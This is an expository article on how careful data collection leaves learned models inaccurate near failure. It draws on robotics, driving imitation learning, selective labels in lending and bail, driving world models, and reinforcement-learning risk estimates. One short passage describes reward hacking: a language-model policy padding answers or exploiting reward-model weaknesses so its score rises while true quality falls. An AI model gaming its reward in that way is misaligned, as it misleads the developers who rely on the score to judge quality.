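# Why learned models are often least accurate near failure

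## How careful data collection removes examples of failure

Many machine-learning systems contain a learned model, a program that learns from recorded examples to predict what will happen next, how dangerous a situation is, or which of two answers people would prefer. These models are usually most accurate on kinds of cases that are common in their records and least accurate on kinds that are rare. When people operate a system carefully, few failures enter the records. This creates a selection effect, a bias caused by how the data are collected, which tends to make a model least accurate where a mistake would do the most harm.

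Suppose a two-legged robot carries boxes in a warehouse. For its first thousand hours, the operators let it walk only at half speed on dry, level floors, and a technician pulls the safety line whenever it leans more than ten degrees. The log holds millions of entries, each with the robot's posture, the command to its motors and its posture a moment later, but none shows a fall. The engineers then train a model on this log and use it to decide whether the robot can take a wet ramp at full speed. The model will output a prediction for a lean of fifteen degrees, even though the log contains nothing about what happens at that angle.

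The robot's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose its next step. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) applies the same term to language models, with the user's prompt as the state, the reply as the action, and the policy as the probabilities that the model gives to possible replies. A *dynamics model* predicts the next state from the current state and action, as the warehouse model does with postures and motor commands. A *critic* estimates a later outcome without predicting the steps in between, such as the chance that the robot falls within ten seconds. When nobody can write a formula for success, as with the helpfulness of a chatbot's reply, developers train a *reward model* on human or AI judgements and use its output as the score.

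*Coverage* means how well the training data represent the situations in which people will use the model. The warehouse log covers slow walking well but has no coverage of the *near-failure region*, the situations in which failure is a few steps away or already unavoidable. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it receives in use. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, expresses the error in use as the error on the training distribution plus a term for the change in distribution. An ordinary test on held-out entries from the same log measures only the first term.

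### Few failures, or none

People who complain of "not enough failure data" may have any of four problems in mind, and the remedies differ.

Suppose the technician had been slower, and the log held ten moments at fifteen degrees of lean. If the true chance of falling from there is one half, an estimate from ten examples has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. A thousand examples would reduce that to 1.6. This is a problem of variance, since the estimate is right on average but too high in some logs and too low in about as many others. If the chance of falling is only 5%, ten examples contain no falls in 60% of logs, so the most common mistake is to estimate the risk as zero. More data of the same kind will gradually reduce these errors.

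The original log has no entry beyond ten degrees, so a model that predicts the robot rights itself from fifteen degrees can fit every entry as well as one that predicts it topples. Another million hours on level floors would not help determine which is right. Zhao proves this in general. If some situations occur in use but never in the training data, we can construct two worlds whose outcomes are opposite in those situations and the same in all others. The training data from the two worlds are identical, so any learning method produces the same model in both, and that model is wrong about those situations in at least one of them.

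The proof does not establish whether the model is wrong in the actual world. Engineers build assumptions into a model, such as that a falling body obeys Newton's laws, and a good assumption can keep the model accurate well outside the range of the data. But that accuracy then comes from the assumption, and engineers cannot use the log to check it.

### An average that hides a rare error

Even a model with a fair number of near-failure examples can be bad at them, because developers usually train and judge models by their average error. Suppose a model errs by 0.01 in ordinary states and by 0.5 near failure. If 0.1% of the logged states lie near failure, its average error on the log is

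0.999 × 0.01 + 0.001 × 0.5 ≈ 0.0105,

which looks excellent. For a policy that spends 20% of its time near failure, the same model has an average error of

0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.108,

about ten times as much. Nothing inside the model has changed between the two lines.

Average error is also a misleading way to choose between models. Suppose a second model reduces the ordinary error from 0.01 to 0.009 but raises the near-failure error from 0.5 to 0.9. Its average error on the log is 0.0099, lower than the first model's, but under the new policy its average error is 0.187. A training procedure that minimises average error will make this trade whenever the model lacks the capacity to be accurate in both places, and a larger log with the same proportions won't prevent it.

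The easy remedy is to report the near-failure error separately. A stronger one is to train the model to reduce error on the worst-scoring group of cases instead of the average error, which Zhao calls group distributionally robust optimisation. Somebody has to label the groups, and the method becomes noisy when a group is small. It does not help with a difficult group that is absent from the training data.

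### An optimiser that finds the errors

The new policy was given in the numerical example, but in practice an optimiser often produces it by searching for the actions that the model scores highest. This search adds an error of its own. If a hundred actions are equally good and the model's errors are random, with no bias and a standard deviation of one point, the action with the highest score will look about 2.5 points better than it is. Its score is too high because the search selected it partly for its error.

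Choosing the highest-scoring options would favour over-optimistic predictions even with perfectly balanced data, so not every such prediction is evidence of missing failures. Thin coverage makes the problem worse, because errors are larger where examples are few and the highest scores are then more likely to come from there. Zhao gives an example from language models. Human raters often prefer detailed answers because the terse ones leave out important qualifications. A reward model fitted to their choices may treat length as a sign of quality, and a policy trained against that reward model then pads its answers. Liu and colleagues also warn that a policy can drift from its starting point and exploit weaknesses in the reward model. If training continues long enough, the score may keep rising while true quality stalls or falls, which researchers call overoptimisation.

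A single batch of failure examples may not cure this problem. The optimiser will move on to whatever errors remain.

### Reweighting the old data

If the trouble is that near-failure states are too rare in the log, an obvious repair is to make each of them count for more. Statisticians call this importance weighting, and *Distribution Shift in Missing Data Imputation* (2026) credits it to work by Shimodaira in 2000. It applies to *covariate shift*, the kind of distribution shift in which some situations become more or less common while the outcomes that follow from any given situation stay the same. Let p(x) be the frequency of situation x in the old data, q(x) its frequency in use, and L(x) the model's error there. Then

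Σ q(x) L(x) = Σ p(x) · w(x) · L(x), with w(x) = q(x) / p(x).

The left side is the average error in use. The right side is an average over the old data, with each example weighted by w(x).

In the numerical example, a near-failure state gets a weight of 0.2 / 0.001 = 200, and an ordinary state gets 0.8 / 0.999, or about 0.8. The weighted average over the log is 0.108, which is the correct value for the new policy, and computing it doesn't require running that policy.

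Weighting increases the variance of the estimate, because one near-failure entry now counts for as much as 250 ordinary ones. By the usual measure of effective sample size (the square of the summed weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights), 10,000 weighted entries are equivalent to about 246 unweighted ones. A log of 1,000 independent entries also has a 37% chance of containing no near-failure states. The weighted estimate from such a log is 0.008, lower than the 0.01 that a plain average would give, so the correction makes the model look safer. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) identifies this instability in finite samples as the standard method's weakness. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, add that in practice people must estimate the weights, and that the weights respond to every change in the inputs,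 including changes unrelated to the outcome. If the new warehouse has different lighting, the weights will vary with the lighting and add noise, even if lighting has no effect on whether robots fall.

Weighting doesn't work if the old policy never enters the near-failure region. There p(x) is zero, so the weight would be 0.2 / 0, and the log has no entry to multiply by it. The sum over the old data leaves the region out. Jiao and colleagues therefore assume that any set of situations with a positive probability in use also has a positive probability in the old data. A log without falls violates this assumption. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) points out that the same assumption is called absolute continuity in measure theory, positivity in causal inference, and support overlap in importance sampling.

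### Selected samples in statistics

Economists encountered this problem decades ago when studying what wages employers would offer women in general. They could observe wages only for women who had jobs, and a woman takes a job only if the offer exceeds the lowest wage she would accept. Having children may change that minimum, so the number of children can seem to affect wage offers in a sample of workers even if employers ignore it.

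Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, showed that this bias has the same form as the bias from leaving a relevant variable out of a regression. Each wage is the sum of a part that the recorded facts predict and a residual, which reflects unrecorded things such as drive or contacts. The residual averages zero over the whole population, but generally not among people who are in the sample because their offers were high. Its average among those people is the missing variable. Heckman proposed a two-stage correction that first estimates each person's chance of appearing in the sample, then uses that chance to calculate the expected residual and adds it to the regression. In the standard version, which assumes normally distributed residuals, the added quantity grows without limit as the chance of appearing falls to zero.

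Unrecorded factors of this kind are one good reason to expect *optimism*, meaning that a model predicts success or safety for actions that fail. Suppose half of all low-income applicants would repay a loan. A loan officer interviews them and accepts only those who seem dependable, of whom 90% repay. The bank's records then show low-income borrowers repaying 90% of the time, and a model trained on income alone will predict 90% for the next low-income applicant, whom no officer has interviewed. Importance weighting by income does not correct this error, because it assumes that people with the same recorded features have the same prospects among accepted borrowers as among new applicants. A robot log has the same flaw if the technician stopped the machine whenever a joint sounded wrong and nobody recorded the sound.

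Lending is a standard example of the *selective labels* problem, in which outcomes exist only for the cases that a decision-maker let through. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes it for bail decisions, where a court finds out whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge grants release. Similarly, a lender sees repayment or default only if it makes the loan, as *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) notes. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that a benchmark drawn from a bank's records measures error only on accepted applicants.

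Lakkaraju and colleagues partly get around the problem by using differences between judges. Lenient judges release some people similar to those whom strict judges jail, so the records contain some outcomes for people of that kind. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) addresses cases on which all the judges agree. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, whoever the judge is. The usual method weights each case by one divided by its probability of appearing in the data. For these people that probability is zero, so the weight is undefined and a model can only extrapolate to them.

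De-Arteaga and colleagues tested how well a model extrapolates to cases without recorded outcomes, using 83,311 referrals to the child maltreatment hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, from 2010 to 2014. Call workers choose which referrals to investigate, and the data show whether the authorities placed the child outside the home within 730 days only for the investigated referrals. A model trained on those referrals gave fairly low risk scores to the ones that workers had confidently dismissed, so its extrapolation matched the workers' judgment on the real data. The researchers then altered the labels so that workers dismissed every referral with a predicted chance of investigation of 90% or less, and all of the dismissed referrals were harmless. A model trained the same way on the altered data overestimated the risk of the dismissed referrals, and a test on the labelled referrals did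 not reveal the error.

To repair the data, they recorded the workers' judgment as the true outcome wherever a case had less than a 5% chance of investigation. This is reasonable only if workers are right when they all agree. Lenders have long done something similar. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes "reject inference", in which lenders fill in the missing outcomes of refused applicants by reweighting or extrapolation.

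The hotline model overestimates danger because call workers pass the suspicious cases on to investigation, which fills the labelled data with dangerous cases. A cautious robot's model should err the other way, because a careful operator lets the safe moves through. The direction of the error depends on what the selection removes and also on the form of the model, as a small example in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows. A lender has two types of applicant, 90% of type −1 and 10% of type +1, and all of them would repay. Its model has a single adjustable number θ, between 0 and some maximum B. It scores each applicant as θ times their type and accepts any score of zero or more. Trained on everybody, the model settles at θ = 0 and accepts all applicants. But if it starts at any θ above 0, it accepts only type +1. They all repay, so retraining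 on them pushes θ up to B, as far from the right answer as it can go. The lender then refuses 90% of its applicants, all of whom would have repaid, while its own records show a perfect repayment rate.

Data made up entirely of successes can make a model's predictions too pessimistic. A model with only one adjustable number cannot raise one type's score without lowering the other's, and refused applicants never produce labels that could correct the error.

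Valdrighi and colleagues propose keeping refused applicants in the training data, assigning each a range of possible repayment probabilities, and training the model to minimize the worst-case loss over those ranges. For the simple linear scoring models in common use, they show that one round of this retraining produces a model within a bounded distance of the one that full information would give. The bound shrinks as the lender refuses fewer people or narrows the ranges. In a simulated lending market, the method closely matched training with every label available. But without outside knowledge, each range runs from 0 to 1 and the bound is loosest.

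A bank can do this because it keeps files on the people it turned away, but the warehouse log has no entry for the ramp that the robot never climbed. Heckman's two-stage correction has the same problem, because estimating the chance that a case appears in the sample requires some record of the cases that did not.

### What should follow if the claim is true

If missing failure data makes learned models weak near failure, their error should grow as situations approach failure. That pattern alone is weak evidence, because falls, skids and collisions are hard to predict for other reasons too. For example, a tiny difference in posture determines whether a foot grips or slips. Even a model trained on perfectly balanced data would probably do worse at fifteen degrees of lean than at two. A better test holds the task fixed and varies how cautious the data-gathering policy is. Theory gives the missing-data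 explanation some support here, since researchers have proved that a risk estimate can worsen as the policy that supplies its data becomes safer.

If data selection has removed failures, the model's errors should also tend to be over-optimistic. Using an optimiser to choose actions produces over-optimistic predictions too, even when no data is missing, so it matters which actions the experimenters score. Over-optimistic predictions for randomly drawn actions indicate a problem with the data. If they appear only for actions the optimiser chose, the search is more likely to be the cause.

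Finally, the error should shrink when developers add examples of failure. This is the most direct of the three tests if the comparison is fair. Extra data of any kind usually helps a model somewhat, so the right control is a second model that gets the same number of additional ordinary examples. For the warehouse robot, the first model would get a few hundred deliberate falls onto a padded floor, and the second would get a few hundred more uneventful walks.

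## Driving and flying systems trained without mistakes

A good driver keeps the car near the middle of its lane, so a recording of good driving has almost no examples of steering back from the edge. In *imitation learning*, a program learns to copy what the driver did in each recorded situation. The copy is never perfect, so sooner or later a small steering error takes the car to a part of the road where the driver never went. The program then has to steer based on a view that is missing from its training data.

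### ALVINN and the shifted camera image

Researchers noticed this problem almost as soon as neural networks began to drive. Around 1990, a small network called ALVINN steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau trained the first version on 1,200 artificial road images, and warned in *ALVINN* that a network learning from a human driver would need examples of returning to the road centre after a mistake. Artificial images could show the road from any position, but a network trained on images of gentle curves did badly on sharp real bends.

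In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau switched to real camera images, recorded while a person drove the van. The software made 14 shifted versions of each image, seven to the left and seven to the right in steps of 0.25 metres, so the van appeared up to 1.75 metres out of place. It also corrected the driver's steering direction to match each shift. After about five minutes of training at 4 miles per hour, the network could steer the van at its top speed of 20 miles per hour.

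Asking the driver to swerve would have produced real examples of recovery, but swerving is dangerous in traffic. Someone would also have had to switch off the learning each time the van headed for the edge, or the network would have learned to steer off course as well.

A later comparison used three versions of the network, each trained on the same number of images. The version trained only on unaltered images soon drove off the right-hand side of a cycle path. Its training drive had ended in a long right-hand bend, and it had picked up a bias towards turning right. The version trained with shifted images kept the van on the path, but on average 29 cm to the right of centre. The third version, trained with shifted images and a store of varied earlier ones, averaged less than 3 cm from the centre. So some of the trouble came from too many recent right turns in the training data, not just from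 the missing recoveries.

### Why small errors compound

Suppose a learner chooses the wrong action in a fraction ε of the situations that the expert meets. If mistakes had no effect on what came next, a trip of T steps would contain about εT of them. But the first mistake may put the car somewhere unfamiliar, where the learner could be wrong at every remaining step. The first mistake has a probability of about ε of happening at any given step, and on average half the trip remains when it does, so the expected number of mistakes is closer to εT × T/2.

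Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the guarantee for ordinary imitation as

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε,

where J(π) is the learner's total cost over the trip, J(π*) is the expert's, and each step costs between 0 and 1. There are problems in which the extra cost really does grow with the square of the length. If the learner instead has an error rate of ε in the situations that it reaches by its own driving, the guarantee becomes

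J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε.

Here u is the most one wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the trip if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If ε = 0.001 and u = 2, the first bound allows an extra cost of 10 over 100 steps, and the second allows 0.2. Over 1,000 steps, the first allows 1,000, which is failure at every step and so no guarantee, while the second allows 2.

The second bound improves on the first only if u is small, which it is when a good driver could correct the mistake within a few steps. If the mistake sends the van into a ravine, u can be as large as T, and the second bound is no better than the first. Training on recoveries therefore helps the learner correct drift, but it can't help in the part of the near-failure region from which no driver could recover. The learner has to learn to avoid that part.

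Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation) to get a low error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches. The expert drives first, and the learner trains on the recording. Then the learner drives, and the expert labels each situation the learner reached with the right action. The learner retrains on these corrections and all the earlier data, and the cycle repeats. In early rounds the expert can make some of the decisions, so that a poor learner doesn't fill the data with situations a better one would never reach.

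The DAgger paper tested the method on a racing game whose track floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. When the expert drove the laps, more data did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling after 15 rounds. Because the two methods can be compared at equal amounts of data, this is close to the test that the missing-data explanation needs, and the result supports that explanation.

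Their second game, *Super Mario Bros.*, shows that the situations missing from the training data need not be dangerous. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before an obstacle. A learner trained on its play would get stuck against an obstacle, and training on more of the expert's play did not help. The learner trained with DAgger travelled about 3,000 units per stage, out of an average length of 4,200 to 4,300. On a handwriting task, where a mistake only passes one wrong letter to the next prediction, DAgger raised accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%. This small gain is what one would expect if compounding errors are the problem, because errors compound little on this task.

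DAgger requires a half-trained learner to control the vehicle during training. Mistakes do little harm in the kart-racing game, which puts a fallen kart back on the track, but on public roads they can cause crashes.

### Sixty days of expert driving

By 2018, researchers at Waymo, Google's self-driving sister company, could test whether more data alone would solve the problem. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a network on about 60 days of continuous expert driving (the paper gives both 30 million and about 26 million as the number of examples). They also made the task easier by replacing raw camera images with a map-like view from above, with other vehicles drawn as boxes, and having the network output the car's path over the next two seconds. The network trained only to imitate would still get stuck behind a car parked on a narrow street or hit it.

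The network could also make errors unrelated to the lack of crashes in its training data. Its input included the car's recent path, and an expert approaching a stop sign is always already slowing down. A network can learn from this to stop only if the car has begun to slow, and then it won't start slowing when it drives alone. To prevent this, Bansal and colleagues hid the recent path in half of the training examples for every version they compared, including the pure imitator.

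To supply the missing mistakes, the researchers took recorded paths, moved the midpoint by up to half a metre in each direction, turned the car by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth curve back to the original start and end. Some of the altered paths ran off the road or through other vehicles, and they deliberately kept these. They gave each altered example a tenth of the weight of a real one so that the network would not learn to drive erratically.

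They also added penalties to the training objective. The collision penalty measures how far the car's predicted position overlaps with the boxes of other road users, and a similar one measures overlap with anything that is not road. On the original data, the collision penalty would soon have stopped mattering, because a network that roughly follows an expert who never crashes produces no overlap to penalise. The altered paths kept producing overlap, so the penalty continued to affect training.

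In simulation, Bansal and colleagues added these ingredients one by one and tested each version on 20 variations of each situation. When the car started off-centre before a bend, the pure imitator recovered in none of the 20. Adding altered paths without the new penalties let the car recover in the half with lower starting speeds. Missing data therefore seems to be the main cause of failure here.

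Versions trained on altered paths, with or without penalties, hit the parked car about half the time, as the pure imitator did. This is probably because the imitation objective rewards the network for copying whatever path it is shown, including one that goes through another car. Halving the weight on imitation made little difference, but switching imitation off entirely for a random half of the examples, leaving only the penalties, cut the collision rate to 10%. Some of the remaining crashes were probably unavoidable, since a few variations started the car too fast to get around the parked one. This version was also somewhat aggressive. Behind a slow car, it twice grazed the left edge of the road while trying to pass, and the version with half-weighted imitation did better.

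Adding examples of failure helps only if training treats them as failures, because a model trained to imitate its data will also imitate the crashes.

In the same experiments, the model with the lower average error was much the worse driver. On 10,000 examples of ordinary expert driving, the pure imitator predicted the expert's path more accurately than the full model did. Its weakness appeared only on altered paths or when it had to drive. The full model went on to drive a real car, though the researchers did not think it was yet a match for conventional motion planning.

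### Eleven thousand deliberate crashes

Drones are cheap enough to crash on purpose. In *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017) had a small hobby drone fly into things 11,500 times in 20 indoor environments, over more than 40 hours of flight. A hull that was cheap to replace protected the rotors.

At first the drone took off, picked a random direction, flew straight until it hit something, and went back to try another direction. The researchers chose random flight to avoid a selection effect in the crashes. A person picking them would have favoured the obstacles that came to mind, and an existing navigation system would have crashed only where it was weak. In a second stage they let the partly trained network fly, so that new crashes came from its own errors, much as DAgger collects corrections on the learner's own driving.

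The accelerometer marked the moment of impact, so nobody had to label the images by hand. Frames from the start of each flight counted as "safe to go straight", frames from just before the impact counted as "not safe", and the researchers threw away those in between. A standard image-recognition network then learned to tell the two apart. In flight, the network scored the whole camera image along with its left and right portions. If the score for straight ahead was high enough, the drone flew on, bearing towards the side with the better score. Otherwise it stopped and turned until the way ahead looked clear.

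The researchers tested it in six places, with five flights for each method. They compared it with flying straight in the best available direction, steering by a network that estimates depth from a single image, and a person with a joystick who could see only the drone's camera image. The table gives the average distance in metres before a collision.

| Test site | Straight line | Depth network | Crash-trained network | Person |
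|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor with glass door | 3.3 | 3.1 | 27.9 | 84.0 |
| Office floor (used in training) | 6.2 | 14.0 | 54.0 | 99.9 |
| Building entrance (used in training) | 2.7 | 13.4 | 42.3 | 119.6 |
| Hallway | 6.2 | 24.9 | 115.2 | 95.7 |
| Hallway with chairs | 2.7 | 25.5 | 86.9 | 69.3 |
| Hall with right-angle turns | 4.2 | 11.6 | 22.4 | 70.6 |

The crash-trained network flew between about two and nine times as far as the depth network, and it beat the person in both hallways. The ratio was largest at the glass door. Glass makes a depth network overestimate the distance to the nearest obstacle, whereas the crash data included collisions with glass.

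Gandhi and colleagues say their results demonstrate the importance of negative data, but the experiment doesn't isolate their effect. The depth network used for comparison had no crashes in its training data, but it also differed in its training images and in what it learned to predict. No version of the new network was trained on an equal number of crash-free flights, and the labelling method couldn't have produced one, because every "not safe" label comes from an impact. A network that copied 40 hours of careful human flying would have been a fairer comparison. The results do show that deliberate failures can be enough to train a useful system when each one costs almost nothing.

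### Simulated crashes and how to check them

A car company can't do this with cars, and waiting for accidents is slow. Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade magazine, reports about one crash per 535,000 miles in the US, with 0.064% of crashes involving a tree. At those rates, a fleet would drive about 836 million miles per tree collision. Waymo (2026) reports nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles in total.

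Waymo addresses this by generating the events in simulation. Its simulator is a *world model*, a large dynamics model that predicts future images. Waymo's version predicts camera images and lidar (laser distance) readings together. Engineers can change a recorded drive to see what would have happened if the car had driven more boldly. They can also place other road users where they like, or describe a scene in words. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac, an elephant, and a broken-down truck facing the wrong way across the road.

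Waymo can reasonably argue that its simulator avoids the selection effect in its fleet's data. The company adapted the simulator from Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied collection of videos, which may well include skids and collisions that a carefully driven fleet would never record. The simulator's lidar output is harder to trust, because ordinary videos contain no lidar readings and the model has to apply what it learned from flat images.

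A simulated emergency needs a realistic scene and an accurate prediction of what happens next. An engineer can supply the scene by asking for a truck across the road, but the simulator has to predict from what it has learned whether the tyres grip and whether the driver behind brakes. If it learned mostly from safe driving, it may predict safe outcomes too often. Waymo's announcement includes many videos of such scenes but no measurements of how often the simulated outcome matches a real one.

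*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested existing world models on 100 scenes that were about to end in a recorded collision. Each model received the current observation and the path the car went on to take, but no information about how other road users would move. The models rarely predicted the crash and mostly predicted that the danger would pass. A planner relying on such a model could not tell a dangerous path from a cautious one.

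Part of that gap is legitimate, because most near-collisions end with somebody braking. A well-calibrated model should therefore predict an escape fairly often, and a test made up only of scenes that ended in a collision will count each such prediction as an error. But the gap persisted very shortly before impact, when the conflict was obvious, and this is hard to explain by uncertainty about the other driver. Testing on a matching set of near misses would help to separate the effect of that uncertainty from model error.

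One remedy is to add bad driving to the world model's training data. *ReSim* (2025) combines real recordings of mostly safe expert driving with data from a conventional simulator, where the car can drive recklessly without hurting anyone. This made the model's predictions follow the car's commanded actions more closely in real-world scenes. However, the realism of the added crashes depends on the conventional simulator. Robotics researchers do something similar by altering recorded demonstrations.

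Simulators can also produce failures that could never happen. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *WM-Cov* that some dangerous-looking simulated events were valid failures by the driving system and others were artefacts of the simulation. If a simulated car appears out of nowhere, the resulting crash is not evidence about the planner. They recommend judging a test programme by the valid, distinct failures it finds, because a raw count also rises when the simulator makes mistakes.

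Even a trivial-looking artefact can do harm. When ALVINN's software shifted an image sideways, it had to fill in the strip of road that the camera had not captured, and its first method smeared the nearest pixels across the gap. The length of the smear happened to correlate closely with the correct steering direction, so the network learned to steer by it. The network then drove poorly on real roads because real camera images have no smear. A more realistic way of filling the gap reduced its steering error on real test images by 37%.

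The most relevant evidence would be agreement between simulated and real results. Wayve, a British self-driving company, says that tests in its GAIA-3 world model closely match real-world driving results and that the rate of rejected synthetic tests has fallen fivefold, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. This is encouraging for ordinary driving, but agreement across a mixed set of tests, like a low average error, can come almost entirely from the uneventful ones. To show that simulated crashes are realistic, a company would have to report agreement separately for crashes and near misses, using real ones that the simulator had not been trained on.

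## Risk estimates that worsen as a reinforcement learning agent becomes safer

A reinforcement learning agent acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its policy to collect more of it. Early in training it crashes often, so it records failures that a program copying an expert who never fails would lack. Crashes become rare as the policy improves. Nearly all the new data then come from safe behaviour, so a risk model trained alongside the policy gets fewer and fewer new examples of failure.

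### An agent that forgets its catastrophes

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, studied how an agent using a deep Q-network (DQN) can return to catastrophes it had learned to avoid. A DQN is a critic, a neural network that estimates the total future reward of each action, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. The network trains on random samples from a replay buffer, a memory of past experience. Once the agent has learned to avoid a catastrophe, uneventful new experience gradually pushes the old catastrophes out of the buffer. The network's estimates for those catastrophic states can then drift, since no examples correct them, until the agent repeats the catastrophe. Keeping all past experience would only slow this down, because catastrophes would make up an ever smaller share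 of each sample.

Adventure Seeker is a toy game built to show the effect. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1, starting somewhere in the middle half. Each turn she moves 0.01 to the left or right, plus some random noise, and earns a reward equal to her position. The hill is highest at the right-hand edge, and she dies if she goes over either edge. The right policy is simply to go right below some threshold and left above it. A DQN quickly found a good policy, but with further training it collapsed into always going right, and the player kept dying occasionally. On Cart-Pole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the DQN settled into a constant rate of catastrophes.

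One remedy is a separate network, the fear model, which predicts the probability that a state will lead to catastrophe within a set number of steps (the fear radius). After each catastrophe, the states within that radius go into a danger buffer, and the earlier states of the episode go into a safe buffer. Each training batch for the fear model takes half its examples from each buffer, however rare catastrophes have become. That rarity also means the danger buffer can keep every state it receives.

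A DQN normally learns by moving its estimate for an action towards a target, which is the reward the agent just received plus the best estimate for the next state. With the fear model, and leaving out the discount on future reward, the target becomes

y = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′).

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the next actions a′, F(s′) is the fear model's output, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in dangerous states. Lipton and colleagues prove that, with an accurate fear model, the penalty lowers average reward by at most λε. If λ is 0.5 and ε is 1%, the loss is at most 0.005 per step. In Adventure Seeker they set λ to 40, so the guarantee is informative only if the best policy spends less than 2.5% of its time in danger.

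A risk model can be accurate but useless if it identifies only states from which failure is unavoidable. With a fear radius of 5, every agent with a fear model stopped dying within 14 runs of Adventure Seeker, but Cart-Pole needed a longer radius. With a short one, some agents survived for millions of steps while others kept failing. In the bad runs, the fear model detected danger only in the last five moves, too late to save the pole, so Lipton and colleagues used a radius of 20.

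Results were mixed on three Atari games in which every lost life counted as a catastrophe. In *Asteroids*, the fear model increased reward and reduced catastrophes. In *Seaquest*, it increased reward but left the number of catastrophes about the same. In *Freeway*, where a chicken scores only by crossing a busy road, the plain DQN scored nothing in a few thousand episodes, while the agent with the fear model learned to cross. That gain has little to do with forgetting, since the plain DQN had learned nothing to forget. More likely, the penalty helped by giving the agent some feedback long before it first scored.

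Forgetting doesn't fully explain the toy results. Lipton and colleagues replayed catastrophes more often when training the plain DQN, which should have fixed the problem if it were only that catastrophes had become rare in the training data, but the DQN did no better. They suspect that the notion of a danger zone is necessary, which would mean that the agent needs labels on the steps leading up to a catastrophe as well as on the catastrophe itself.

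### The safety paradox

Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, describe a problem that would remain even if the agent forgot nothing. They argue that as a policy becomes safer, the time until it fails becomes longer and more variable, which makes the risk harder to estimate. A poor risk estimate then makes the policy less safe. They call this the safety paradox.

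Their critic is a *feasibility function*. A state is feasible under a policy if no state that the policy might ever reach from it breaks the safety rule. A feasibility function is any function that is zero or negative in exactly the feasible states. The one they analyse is

F(x) = E[γ^N],

where x is the starting state, N is the number of steps until the first violation, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and E is the average over the paths that the policy might take. If the policy never breaks the rule, N is infinite and F is 0. If x itself breaks the rule, N is 0 and F is 1. With γ = 0.99, a certain violation ten steps away gives 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90.

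To estimate F(x), we can run the policy K times from x and average γ^N over the runs. Call this estimate F̂(x). Their first theorem is about infeasible states and assumes that N has a finite mean μ and a finite variance σ² in each of them. The average relative error then has an upper bound:

E[ |F̂ − F| / F ] ≤ |ln γ| σ / √K + (ln γ)² σ² / γ^μ.

The mean of N can be finite only if a violation eventually occurs with probability 1. So the theorem doesn't cover a state from which the policy usually avoids violations forever, which is what most people would mean by a safe policy.

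The bound is also loose because more runs reduce its first term but not its second, while the true error of an average shrinks towards zero as K grows.

The second theorem gives conditions under which σ² rises as the policy becomes safer. It requires a continuous measure of the distance to a violation, such as the gap between a robot and the nearest obstacle, that is zero only in states that break the rule and changes by at most δ in one step. One policy is "safer" than another in a given state if its next step is less likely to reduce this distance.

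The theorem then compares two policies over a set of states that are far from violation and infeasible under both policies. In each state, both policies must have at least an even chance of moving closer to violation. The theorem also assumes that the time the agent takes to get the first δ closer has little to do with the time it takes to go the rest of the way. Specifically, the absolute covariance of the two times must be at most half the variance of the first. Under these assumptions, if one policy is safer throughout the set, its variance σ² is at least as large as the other's in every state.

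One step of the proof does not seem fully justified. It changes the policy in one state at a time and treats the variance in all other states as fixed, but any state that leads to the changed one inherits some of its variance. The inherited variance would often rise too, so the conclusion is plausible, and we can check it directly in a simple example.

### Ten steps from failure

Suppose an agent is ten steps from failure. Each move takes it one step closer with probability p and one step further away otherwise. The time it takes to get one step closer than before has a mean of 1/(2p − 1) and a variance of 4p(1 − p)/(2p − 1)³. It has to do this ten times, and the ten times are independent, so the total has ten times that mean and ten times that variance. (In their own version of this example, Yang and colleagues multiply the variance by the square of the number of steps, which would be right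 only if all ten stages always took equally long.)

With γ = 0.99 and 100 runs, the results are:

| | p = 0.9 | p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean steps to failure | 12.5 | 50 |
| Variance of steps to failure | 7.0 | 1,200 |
| Upper bound on average relative error | 0.35% | 23.5% |
| Actual average relative error | 0.2% | 2.1% |

The last row uses the exact mean and variance of γ^N and treats the average of 100 runs as normally distributed. The safer policy does have the larger error, but the error grows only about tenfold and would still hardly matter in practice, while the bound grows nearly seventyfold. Most of the growth in the bound comes from the second term, which more data can't reduce.

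The example gives both policies 100 runs from the same state. A real agent that has become safer also reaches dangerous states less often, so it has fewer examples from them. If it had only four runs from this state at p = 0.6, the average error would be roughly 11%. The theorems assume a fixed number of runs, so they omit this effect, though it is probably the more important of the two.

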